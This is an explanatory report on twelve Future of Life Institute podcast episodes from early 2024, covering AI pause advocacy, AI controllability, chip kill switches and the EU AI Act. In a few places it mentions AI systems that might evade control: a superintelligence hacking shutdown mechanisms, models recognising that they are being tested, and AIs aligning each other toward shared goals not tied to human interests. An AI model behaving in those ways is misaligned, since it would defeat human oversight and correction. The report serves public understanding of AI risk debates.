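# The Future of Life Institute Podcast, January to June 2024: guests, arguments and the policy events around them

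## The podcast and its twelve episodes

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works to reduce the risk of global catastrophe, chiefly from AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change. The physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, and others founded it in 2014. The institute gives grants, runs educational projects and argues its case at the United Nations, in Washington and in Brussels. Filan (2025), introducing an interview with Aguirre, called it one of the oldest and most prominent organisations concerned with existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future.

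FLI published twelve episodes of its podcast between January and June 2024. The guests argued about whether anyone could control advanced AI and whether people should stop building it. In the same six months, the European Parliament passed the EU AI Act, and governments and AI companies met at a summit in Seoul.

Most people who had heard of FLI by then knew it for an open letter. The letter, dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Laboratories and outside experts were to spend the time writing shared safety rules that independent auditors could check. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk,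 but no major laboratory stopped. Tegmark had recorded a long interview a few hours before the letter came out, and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Summary*, gives his reasons for urgency. Among them were that training a model on something as simple as predicting the next word had produced surprisingly complex and general behaviour, and that current models were known to be inefficient, so small improvements could bring large gains.

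The podcast is older than the letter. Ariel Conn and then Lucas Perry hosted it before Gus Docker. Docker studied philosophy and computer science at the University of Copenhagen and, according to his FLI biography, is active in Effective Altruism Denmark, part of a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Perry covered a wide range of subjects. In early 2021, according to the episode list at My Podcast Data, he discussed drone swarms, the abolition of nuclear weapons, digital physics and, in a special release, spiritual awakening. Docker's 2024 episodes keep closer to catastrophic risk. Episodes usually have one host and one guest and last an hour or more. FLI now describes the show as weekly, but in the first half of 2024 an episode came out about every two weeks, with two gaps of three weeks.

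FLI's *About* page describes the podcast as part of a mission that includes policy advocacy. This matters most for the episodes on stopping AI development, because the host works for FLI, which wrote the pause letter. The host's affiliation doesn't necessarily make the interviews uncritical.

### Terms

Several guests disagree about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive or whether anyone should build it. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. An intelligence explosion is one proposed route from AGI to superintelligence, in which AI becomes good enough at AI research to speed up its own improvement, and the improved AI speeds it up further. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend for it.

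A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time, and usually one of the most expensive to train. GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023. In this debate, a pause means a halt to training models more capable than the existing ones, which people could keep using. FLI asked for a six-month pause in its letter, while the campaign group PauseAI asks for one with no fixed end.

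One standard objection to a pause is hardware overhang. Factories would keep making chips while training was stopped, so computing power would build up and could allow a sudden jump when training resumed. Suppose the largest training run companies can afford doubles in size every year. After a three-year halt, the first new run could use eight times the computing power of the last one, and researchers would have had no models of intermediate size to learn from. The problem would be less serious if a pause also slowed the production and purchase of chips.

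Compute governance means regulating AI by monitoring or limiting the chips and computing power used to train it. Its appeal is that advanced chips are physical objects that few companies can make, whereas anyone can copy software. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, often run before release. A company's safety framework is its published statement of which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model shows them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. The EU AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can do many different tasks and be built into many products. This includes every frontier model of 2024 and many weaker ones.

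### Who came on, and to talk about what

Nine of the twelve episodes are about AI and three are about war between great powers.

The war episodes are *Carl Robichaud on Preventing Nuclear War* (2024), *Annie Jacobsen on Nuclear War* (2024) and *Christian Ruhl on Preventing World War III* (2024). None of their chapter titles mentions AI. The first two each have a chapter on time pressure in nuclear decisions. About sixteen minutes of Ruhl's episode cover biological catastrophe and germicidal ultraviolet light, the only sustained treatment of biotechnology in the six months. Its last chapter is on the collapse of ancient civilisations. Climate change, the fourth danger on FLI's list, has no episode or chapter.

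The nine AI episodes cover several different subjects. Two are about halting or restricting development: FLI's *Special* (2024) with Flo Crivello, and *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting* (2024). Two others are about why advanced AI might escape control: *Roman Yampolskiy on Shoggoth, Scaling Laws, and Evidence for AI being Uncontrollable* (2024) and *Liron Shapira on Superintelligence Goals* (2024). *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI* (2024) is about whether humanity should ever build AGI, and *Katja Grace on the Largest Survey of AI Researchers* (2024) covers what AI researchers expect. The other three are about effects on people's lives, some of them already visible in 2024: *Sneha Revanur on the Social Effects of AI* (2024), *Christian Nunes on Deepfakes (with Max Tegmark)* (2024) and *Anton Korinek on Automating Work and the Economics of an Intelligence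 Explosion* (2024). A deepfake is a realistic AI-made image, recording or video of something a person never did or said.

The dates below come from FLI's episode pages. Those pages don't include running times, so for eleven episodes the length given is the start time of the last chapter, which is somewhat shorter than the full episode. The twelfth, Faggella's, runs 1 hour 45 minutes according to the directory GetPodcast, about 19 minutes past the start of its last chapter.

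| Date (2024) | Guest | Role at the time | Length (h:mm) | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 January | Carl Robichaud | Co-leads nuclear weapons policy at Longview Philanthropy | over 1:33 | The new nuclear arms race and how to lower the risk |
| 19 January | Flo Crivello (interviewer: Nathan Labenz) | Founder and chief executive of Lindy, an AI assistant company | over 0:42 | AI as a new form of life; regulation and shutting down chips |
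| 2 February | Roman Yampolskiy | Professor of computer science, University of Louisville | over 1:23 | Whether people can explain, verify or control AI |
| 16 February | Sneha Revanur | Founder of Encode Justice, a youth organisation on AI policy | over 0:50 | Social effects of AI; AI ethics and AI safety |
| 29 February | Holly Elmore | Executive director, PauseAI US | over 1:28 | The case for pausing frontier AI, and protest |
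| 14 March | Katja Grace | Co-founder and lead researcher, AI Impacts | over 1:05 | A survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers |
| 5 April | Annie Jacobsen | Journalist and author | over 1:17 | How a nuclear war could unfold, second by second |
| 19 April | Liron Shapira | Technology entrepreneur | over 1:21 | Why a superintelligence might have dangerous goals |
| 3 May | Dan Faggella | Founder of Emerj, an AI market research company | 1:45 | Whether to build AGI, and who gains power from it |
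| 24 May | Christian Nunes, with Max Tegmark | President, National Organization for Women; co-founder of FLI | over 0:34 | Deepfakes, their victims and the law |
| 7 June | Christian Ruhl | Senior researcher, Founders Pledge | over 1:25 | US–China war risk, hotlines, biological risks |
| 21 June | Anton Korinek | Professor of economics, University of Virginia | over 1:09 | Automation, wages and the economics of an intelligence explosion |

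Together that is at least fourteen and a half hours of talk, more than four of them on war.

Unlike the other guests, Crivello was interviewed by Nathan Labenz, who hosts a separate podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, so the questions are not evidence of Docker's interests. FLI marked the episode as a special. Labenz also interviewed Grace about her survey in *Surveying 2,700+ AI Researchers on the Industry's Future*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, and a quotation from it could easily be misattributed to her FLI interview.

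FLI's notes seldom describe a guest's work; most link to a website instead. According to Clearer Thinking, another interview podcast, Robichaud spent more than a decade leading grantmaking on nuclear security at the Carnegie Corporation of New York before joining Longview, which advises large donors. Ruhl also works in philanthropy. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where he posts as christian.r, he describes his work at Founders Pledge as research on global catastrophic risks. Jacobsen is a Pulitzer Prize finalist. Mechanic (2024), in *An interview with Annie Jacobsen, author of ‘Nuclear War’*, describes her book *Nuclear War: A Scenario* as new. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists republished the interview from Mother Jones on 1 April, four days before her FLI episode came out. Pillay (2024) wrote in TIME that Grace had released her survey that January and that it was the largest of its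 kind.

Elmore, Revanur and Nunes appeared as campaigners for quite different causes. In *#6 Holly Elmore on pausing AI, protesting, warning shots & more*, Hastings-Woodhouse introduces Elmore as an advocate of pausing AI who also organises protests against AI companies. Korinek is an academic, and a later University of Richmond biography also lists him as a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

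None of the twelve guests worked at the time for a government, a regulator or a company that trains frontier models, though listeners heard a good deal about what people in those jobs should do.

### Policy events of the same months

- **2 February:** Ambassadors of the EU's member states approve the final text of the AI Act, the Union's general law on AI.
- **16 February:** Twenty technology companies sign an accord in Munich against deceptive AI content in elections.
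- **13 March:** The European Parliament adopts the AI Act.
- **21 March:** The UN General Assembly adopts a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI.
- **1 April:** Britain and the United States agree to cooperate on testing advanced AI models.
- **14 May:** American and Chinese officials hold talks on AI in Geneva.
- **17 May:** Google DeepMind publishes its first safety framework.
- **21 May:** The Council of the EU gives the AI Act its final approval.
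- **21–22 May:** Governments and AI companies meet at the summit in Seoul.

Some episodes came out on the day of a policy event or shortly after it. Revanur's episode, which has a chapter on AI influence in elections, came out on the day of the Munich accord. Grace's came out the day after the Parliament's vote, and Nunes's two days after the Seoul summit ended. The timing is weak evidence of a connection, because FLI lists publication dates, not recording dates, and an interview published the day after a vote was very likely recorded before it.

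No episode title, summary or chapter title names the AI Act or the Seoul summit. Only one of the 123 chapter titles across the twelve episodes names a particular act of government: "Biden's executive order on AI", in the Crivello episode. That chapter lasts less than three minutes and is about an order that Biden signed in October 2023. The Nunes episode has seven and a half minutes on deepfake legislation, and its notes link to amendments that FLI had recommended to lawmakers.

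The chapter titles don't mention the EU AI Act or the summit, more likely because Docker builds interviews around a guest's subject than because the institute had little interest in Brussels. None of these guests had European law as a subject, and Filan's introduction mentions improving the Act among the things FLI works on. A guest may still have mentioned the Act or the summit in passing, since chapter titles would not show it.

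### The surviving records

The audio and video are the best evidence of what a guest said, in what tone, and in answer to what question. Guests sometimes misspeak, though, so a recording doesn't always show what they believe. In his Clearer Thinking interview, Robichaud said "Stanislav Arkhipov" when he meant Vasily Arkhipov, the Soviet naval officer who opposed firing a nuclear torpedo in 1962. The interview's page carries a correction.

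In earlier years FLI also published transcripts. Its page for *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021) has links to three of the papers discussed, followed by a transcript with the speakers' names. The 2024 pages have a one- or two-sentence summary, chapter times and usually a link. FLI's newer podcast site adds audio and video players but no transcript.

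The show notes list each episode's topics in order, and the gap between two chapter times shows how long the conversation stayed on a topic. Elmore and Docker, for instance, spent about nine minutes on hardware overhang and almost eighteen on safety research during a pause. The notes mostly don't show what the guest believes. Ten of the fourteen chapter titles in Shapira's episode are questions, such as "Can AI defend us against AI?", and readers can't tell his answers from the titles. A few summaries do include a view. According to his episode's summary, Crivello expects AGI in two to eight years, or between 2026 and 2032, and Revanur's summary describes the divide between AI ethics and AI safety as "illusory".

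Third-party apps offer machine transcripts of some episodes, including one on Metacast for Robichaud's. These transcripts usually get the wording right but often get names wrong. Those without speaker labels can mislead more seriously, because interviewers often raise objections they do not hold, in the first person and at length. Without labels, Docker's objection to a pause and Elmore's reply run together as one block of text. Readers can safely attribute a passage when the context makes the speaker clear, for example when someone describes running her own survey, but otherwise they have to listen to the recording.

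Many of the guests have written or spoken on the same subjects elsewhere. The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy* has a section on hardware overhang, as does her FLI interview. Ruhl's article on the problems with US–China hotlines appeared on 24 June, seventeen days after his episode. Such material is good evidence of what a guest thinks, but it cannot show that the guest said it to Docker, or said it in the same form.

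## January and February 2024: controlling AI and pausing it

FLI released its interview with Holly Elmore on 29 February, the last of five episodes in these two months. A full machine-made transcript is available. Elmore opened by arguing that companies are building something they can't control, that people need time to learn how to control it, and that they may find that no version of it is safe.

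### What PauseAI asked for

PauseAI wants a global, indefinite pause on the development of frontier models. Safety research could continue, and so could work on narrow AI that threatens neither extinction nor social upheaval. Docker suggested that the pause cover models that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and Elmore treated that as one example of how to measure frontier AI. She defines the demand by its intended result, that nobody gets dangerous capabilities before people can deal with them.

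She would not say what should end the pause. She argued that companies must give the public a reasonable guarantee of safety, and that the public doesn't have to provide a list of conditions for starting again. She thought a pause of even a century might be wise. Her view of the burden of proof is hard to fault, since drug makers have to show that their products are safe and patients aren't expected to design the trials. But it is less useful to a government deciding whether to sign a treaty, because the government will want to know what it is promising and for how long.

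Her model for that treaty is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Five states keep their nuclear weapons under it, and the other members give up the option in return for help with civilian nuclear power. Elmore thought the United Nations and its members had enforced it well, but that something similar might not be strict enough for AI, because it is harder to see who is training a model. The treaty also hasn't stopped four more states from getting nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left and built a bomb. The world has survived this so far, but if Elmore is right about the danger of AI, it might not survive even one superintelligence built outside an AI treaty.

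The treaty also did not stop its nuclear members from competing with one another. That competition was the subject of Carl Robichaud's episode on 6 January. The Future of Life Institute's summary lists a new nuclear arms race, how much leaders and ideologies matter for nuclear risk, and how to reach a stable era of low risk. By then China was expanding its long-small arsenal, and Russia had suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads. New START expired in February 2026.

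To enforce a pause, Elmore usually proposes compute governance. She compared advanced chips to nuclear material because the supply is limited, it comes through more or less one chain, and an outside body can monitor it. She admitted that limits on chips would hold back models only until algorithms got better at using the same hardware.

Docker asked whether a century without advanced AI would leave people exposed to pandemics or climate change. Elmore answered that rushing to build AGI to meet those threats would be far more dangerous than the threats themselves. She said there are many more ways to harm a complicated system than to improve it, and that defences take time to develop. Docker objected that most technologies have been good on balance. She largely agreed, but described a sawtooth pattern in which the harm comes first and people adapt afterwards, as they did with spam and telephone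 scams. She feared that the first harm from AI could be too large to adapt to.

### Hardware overhang

Docker said the most common objection to a pause was overhang, in algorithms and training data as well as chips. Elmore replied that people who raise it usually imagine that training stops and nothing else changes. Data centres buy most of the best chips, so manufacturers would make fewer of them and probably wouldn't stockpile them through a long pause. Engineers would take other jobs, and the companies might lose funding. She also cited a report by Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, which FLI's next guest, Katja Grace, co-founded. She said Heninger had looked for overhangs in other technologies and found hardly any.

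A hypothetical example shows how much her point about demand matters. Suppose the computing power that companies can afford for one training run grows fourfold a year, and they pause training for two years. If growth continues at that rate, the next run will use 4 × 4 = 16 times as much computing power as the last. If falling demand slows growth to twofold a year, the next run will use only 4 times as much, the same increase as in one year before the pause. Without a pause, companies would also have reached 16 times in two years, but they would have had an intermediate model to test their safety methods on.

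Elmore's answer about chips was good, but it only partly addressed overhang, because algorithms could also improve during a pause. Docker pointed out that algorithms are useful for many things besides frontier models, so research on them might continue while demand for chips fell. Suppose, again only for illustration, that better algorithms double each year what a given amount of computing power can do. The two-year pause with slow chip growth then ends in a jump equivalent to 4 × 4 = 16 after all (against 64 with no pause). Elmore said that she wasn't an expert on algorithmic progress and didn't know how generally useful such algorithms were.

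She did take one lesson from the objection, that a pause should start early. If existing chips are enough to train a dangerous model, a ban comes too late, because a rule-breaker needs only one successful training run. A pause therefore has to start while there is still a margin between the best existing model and the first dangerous one.

### Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's Superalignment

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic's own models were then at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or would show early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic promised to test its models during training and to stop if they reached a level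 for which it did not yet have the safety measures.

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Docker made the case against stopping AI development before anyone has seen a dangerous model. Many safety researchers at the companies say they need the most advanced models to find out whether their methods work. He contrasted them with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which did theoretical work on alignment for years before capable models existed and was dissatisfied with some of the results.

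Elmore thought the policy was better than nothing, since the alternative was no promise to stop at all, and critics could now hold Anthropic to its word. But the promise was non-binding. She also distrusted evaluations, saying, "All they are is just asking the model stuff." She said companies might already have made a dangerous model without knowing how to test for the danger. She compared the method to clearing a minefield by taking a step and seeing what happens. If a model failed, she couldn't see what Anthropic would do except train another in much the same way and hope for a different result.

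Her description understates the tests, because evaluators were already giving models long practical tasks as well as questions. But her main point still holds, since a test that finds no dangerous ability may have missed it. Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections as a precaution because it could not rule out, from its evaluations, that the model needed them.

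Elmore was even more critical of what some people call a surgical pause, a halt timed for just before models become dangerous. Timing such a halt requires knowing when models will become dangerous, and anyone who then broke the rules would be only one step from building a dangerous model. She asked why researchers needed to interpret the largest models when they didn't yet understand the smallest. One reason is that some problems, such as a model recognising that it is being tested, appear mainly in capable models. She accepted that an international body might build the next model for research if everything else had failed.

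Anthropic has since weakened the promise that Docker was defending. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to unilaterally stop training whenever its safeguards fell behind, arguing that stopping alone would leave the field to less careful developers. Even so, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the next model, from November to January, in a paragraph reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Amodei wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to work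 such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

Here a company stopped before any test had forced it to, which is closer to Elmore's idea of a cushion than the 2023 policy was, but still very far from her demand. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But other companies keep going when one pauses, and the AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* and found that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

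Elmore also had doubts about Superalignment, the project OpenAI announced in July 2023 to work out within four years how to control superintelligence. OpenAI planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person and have it do much of the work. Elmore, a former computational biologist, compared this to two proteins whose only function is to bind to each other. Their sequences can change very fast and end up unrecognisable, because each has to fit only the other. An AI that aligns another AI might likewise settle on something that suits both AIs, with nothing to tie the result to human interests. She called this a very uninformed critique, and the plan did include human checks, at least at first. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than three months after the episode, when its leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left, and before anyone could find out whether those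 checks would be enough. Leike said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products.

### Antitrust law, China and one question about the EU

Docker asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind could pause together if all three wanted to. Elmore had heard Anthropic say that antitrust law prevented it from even discussing this. She didn't know how true that was, but thought a company could surely announce, without colluding, that it would stop if its rivals did.

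In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that the plaintiffs treat the leaders' public support for slowing down as an unlawful agreement among competitors. Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay that month, and his November essay was a sequel to it, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The plaintiffs may well lose, but public statements of roughly the kind Elmore thought harmless were enough to bring a suit, so Anthropic's caution in 2024 looks less like an excuse than she suspected.

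OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have nevertheless proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026). Elmore had asked for that burden of proof in 2024, but she wanted governments to impose it and said she trusted regulators more than companies, even if the companies knew more.

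Elmore usually answers questions about China by saying that the United States should pause either way. If a neighbour is building a bomb that could blow up in his face, she said, it makes no sense to start building one too. She added that the Chinese government can decide such things centrally, that it worries about chatbots criticising the Communist Party, and that it had shown some interest in a pause at the United Nations. Docker countered that an American company might be more likely to build an aligned superintelligence, and by getting there first could keep a Chinese one from appearing. Elmore replied that justifications like this had got the world into its present position. That explains the race but doesn't quite answer him. A better answer, which follows from her own premises, is that getting there first makes nobody safer if the winner can't control what it has built. Her argument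 that America could safely pause first because it was ahead is weaker now, since Amodei says the lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

The EU came up once, when Docker asked whether the United States, China or the EU needed legislation, or whether an international body would be too weak to matter. Elmore mentioned the United Nations in reply and said that an agreement between the United States and China would achieve much of what was needed. Neither mentioned the AI Act, although they were probably talking within days of 2 February, when the member states' ambassadors approved its final text.

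That date comes from a protest that Elmore told Docker she was holding at OpenAI in a few days. A PauseAI list from that winter shows a single upcoming event, at OpenAI in San Francisco on 12 February. VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI* quotes her asking there for "a global, indefinite pause on frontier development of AGI until it's safe". So she and Docker recorded the interview about three weeks before its release. One episode can't establish the lag for the whole series, but it suggests that interviews were usually a few weeks old when released.

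Protest was also the last subject of the interview. Elmore said that PauseAI's protests work mainly through press coverage, and that she kept them lawful and free of stunts. That restraint became more important to the group after someone tried to firebomb Altman's home in April 2026. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, described PauseAI US as one of the groups facing questions after the attack.

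### Yampolskiy on whether anyone could control it

Elmore gave alignment by default, the possibility that AI's goals simply turn out to match people's, about a 15 per cent chance. Roman Yampolskiy's episode of 2 February has a chapter of just over eight minutes on the same question, after one of about eight minutes on evidence that AI is uncontrollable and a shorter one on verification. The Future of Life Institute's notes list these topics but not his answers, so his argument has to come from other sources.

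Yampolskiy set out his argument at length in *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, a book published the same month. He argues that a full explanation of what a very large model does would be too complicated for a person to follow, and a simpler one would leave things out. Nobody can predict exactly what a much more intelligent agent will do, since anyone who could would be as intelligent as the agent. Proving that software is safe requires a verifier, which itself needs verifying, and a system that keeps learning soon differs from the version that was verified. He concludes that people can't guarantee control of a superintelligence.

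That conclusion is plausible but weaker than it sounds. People fly even though nobody can guarantee that an airliner won't crash. His answer is that one failure of a superintelligence could be final. On The Great Simplification (2026), another podcast, he compared the task to building a "perpetual safety machine" that never slips up, however advanced AI becomes. Suppose the chance of disaster were 1 per cent every year. The chance of getting through a century would then be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. But that figure assumes the risk stays constant. If it started at 1 per cent and halved every year as methods improved, the total would never exceed 2 per cent. So his conclusion also depends on safety methods not improving fast enough, which the three limits don't establish.

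Quentin Pope and Nora Belrose, two AI researchers whom Elmore named as believers in alignment by default, published the strongest reply of the period in *AI is easy to control* (2023). They argue that developers can inspect and change every number inside a model, which no parent or employer can do with a human brain, and can run it through millions of situations and correct it in each. They add that models learn from human writing, so they pick up human values early. The argument fits much of how chatbots behave. Its weak point is that developers can correct only the faults they recognise, and recognising them gets harder as a model's work goes beyond what its supervisors can check. Yampolskiy's case is about superintelligence, where that problem would be at its worst, so well-behaved chatbots are only modest evidence against it.

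Yampolskiy's proposal goes further than Elmore's. He told The Great Simplification that a pause isn't enough and that he wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in June 2024 (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*) that he saw no good long-term outcome for humanity if people create one.

### Crivello's kill switch

Flo Crivello's episode seems to be a re-release of an older conversation. The Cognitive Revolution's *Lindy AI Founder Flo Crivello on Biden's Executive Order and AI Safety* has the same two speakers discussing the same subjects in the same order, with each subject starting about three minutes later than in the Future of Life Institute (FLI) chapter list. Labenz says during it that the British AI safety summit is going on, which dates the conversation to 1 or 2 November 2023, eleven weeks before FLI's release.

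Crivello is a libertarian who used to work at Uber, where he saw regulatory capture firsthand, with established interests bending rules to keep out competitors. He expected it with AI too ("we're going to screw up 90% of it") but still supported regulation because human extinction might be at stake. He told people who called the warnings a capture scheme by OpenAI that the company was founded on those worries, so it would have had to plan the capture of an industry that didn't yet exist.

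Crivello most wanted a switch to turn off advanced chips. Every data-centre GPU, the type of chip that trains large models, would carry a small receiver like the ones that pick up GPS signals, and a central authority could shut down all these GPUs with one broadcast. Phones and laptops would go on working. The plan is conceivable because a government could impose the receiver on any of three companies: ASML, which builds the machines that make chips; TSMC, which makes the chips; and Nvidia, which designs them. When Labenz asked how it would work in detail, Crivello said that he hadn't seen much research, and he granted that a rogue superintelligence might hack the chips or the satellites first. He didn't mention that a signal able to stop the world's data centres would also be a very attractive target for hostile governments and criminals.

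He preferred controls on chips to rules for each application, because thousands of start-ups build applications and nobody can monitor them all. He compared chips to enriched uranium, which no government would sell freely on a written promise not to make bombs.

Crivello's forecast creates a problem for a pause on training. He defined AGI more narrowly than most people do, as an AI good enough at software, chip design or AI research to improve itself. He gave it a better than even chance of arriving within two to eight years of the recording, between late 2025 and late 2031. He believed that GPT-4 already had the critical component and that the rest was engineering around the model. If so, a ban on training larger models wouldn't stop the dangerous work from continuing with existing ones, and the overhang would already exist. Labenz doubted this at first, pointing out that GPT-4 couldn't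 play tic-tac-toe. Crivello answered that self-improvement doesn't require that ability, and Labenz found his analysis "pretty compelling".

### Revanur on ethics and safety

Sneha Revanur's episode of 16 February was about a dispute among people who all want limits on AI. People in AI ethics mostly study present harms such as biased algorithms, surveillance and lost work, while those in AI safety mostly study future catastrophes. Each side has accused the other of distracting from what matters. The Future of Life Institute calls the divide illusory in its episode notes, which list a chapter of nearly ten minutes on it but don't include her reasons.

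Her organisation's record is fair evidence for the view. Revanur founded Encode Justice in 2020 to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk-scoring algorithms, a classic ethics cause. In 2024 the group co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill aimed at catastrophic harm from the largest models, which the governor vetoed. Elmore, too, told Docker that only a pause would work against every AI harm that hadn't happened yet, from job losses to extinction.

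But she also described infighting within the pause movement over how much to talk about extinction, and thought the causes do compete once people turn to narrower measures. A rule that an AI must identify itself as an AI, which Revanur also discussed, helps people a chatbot might deceive but does almost nothing to keep a superintelligence under control. Independent testing before release could serve both camps, depending on what the testers look for.

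## March and April 2024: the EU AI Act vote and what AI researchers expected

On 13 March 2024 the European Parliament adopted the AI Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The next day FLI released Gus Docker's interview with Katja Grace about the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time, in which they forecast how AI will develop. The Act mostly regulates how people use AI, but its rules for the largest models also concern that development.

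### What the Act requires

The Act bans some uses of AI, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and building face-recognition databases from pictures scraped off the internet. High-risk uses stay legal but carry duties. For example, a company that sells software for sorting job applications has to assess and reduce the risks, keep logs and make sure people can oversee the system, according to the European Parliament's press release on the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. At a lower level of risk, users must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, and deepfakes must be labeled. Most AI carries even less risk and is subject to no new duties.

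This scheme suits a CV sorter better than a model like GPT-4, which can sort CVs and do many other things. The Act therefore has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. Every provider of these models must respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training material. If a model poses a "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

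The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Ten thousand chips that each manage 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would reach that threshold in 10^25 ÷ (10^4 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at roughly twice the threshold. This is a mild kind of compute governance, because a company that crosses the threshold has to test and report but can go on training, whereas Holly Elmore had asked for a pause two weeks earlier. She had admitted that limits on chips become less effective as algorithms improve, and the same is true of the threshold.

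FLI had lobbied for rules of this kind. The European Commission's 2021 proposal dealt with particular uses of AI, and FLI argued that it should also cover general-purpose systems, because otherwise the duties would fall on small companies that build products and not on the developers of the underlying models. When France, Germany and Italy proposed in November 2023 to leave such models to codes of conduct, FLI campaigned against the idea. The final law has binding duties, but many others had pressed for them and it is hard to say how much FLI contributed.

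FLI also covered the law closely, but not on the podcast. Risto Uuk, who worked on EU policy for the institute, wrote the EU AI Act Newsletter, which followed the negotiations and came out about every two weeks. People could get news from Brussels there, which is probably part of the reason Docker left the subject alone.

### What applies now

The Council of the EU gave the AI Act final approval on 21 May 2024, and the Act entered into force on 1 August. Its duties start in stages, and in 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the start dates. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists the current dates.

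| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The eight original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, at first without fines for their providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without consent; marking of AI-made content by systems already on sale before August 2026 |
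| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties of companies that sell high-risk systems would have begun, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one of the standards.

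Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes more cosmetic than real and said Brussels had only gained time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a later deadline doesn't change. She is a little harsh, because the amendment did stop the Act from applying directly to machinery, as the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. Companies also now only have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure it. But if the remaining standards are late again, companies will be in the same position in 2027.

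The delay did not affect the duties for frontier models, the part of the Act closest to what FLI's guests were worried about. Those duties apply today. The Commission hasn't yet asked for standards on them and points companies to a code of practice, which does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that a standard would.

### The survey Grace discussed

Docker and Grace spent the first eighteen minutes of their interview on the surveys that her group, AI Impacts, runs. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the October 2023 survey. The researchers collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They reached 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for taking part, and got 2,778 responses (15 per cent). They put most questions to a random subset of respondents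 to keep the survey short.

The main forecast was for "high-level machine intelligence", the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a stricter condition than AGI. Together the respondents gave it a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and an even chance by 2047. In the 2022 survey, the date for an even chance was 2060, so it moved thirteen years earlier in a little over one year, after moving only one year between 2016 and 2022. The release of ChatGPT between the last two surveys probably explains much of the shift.

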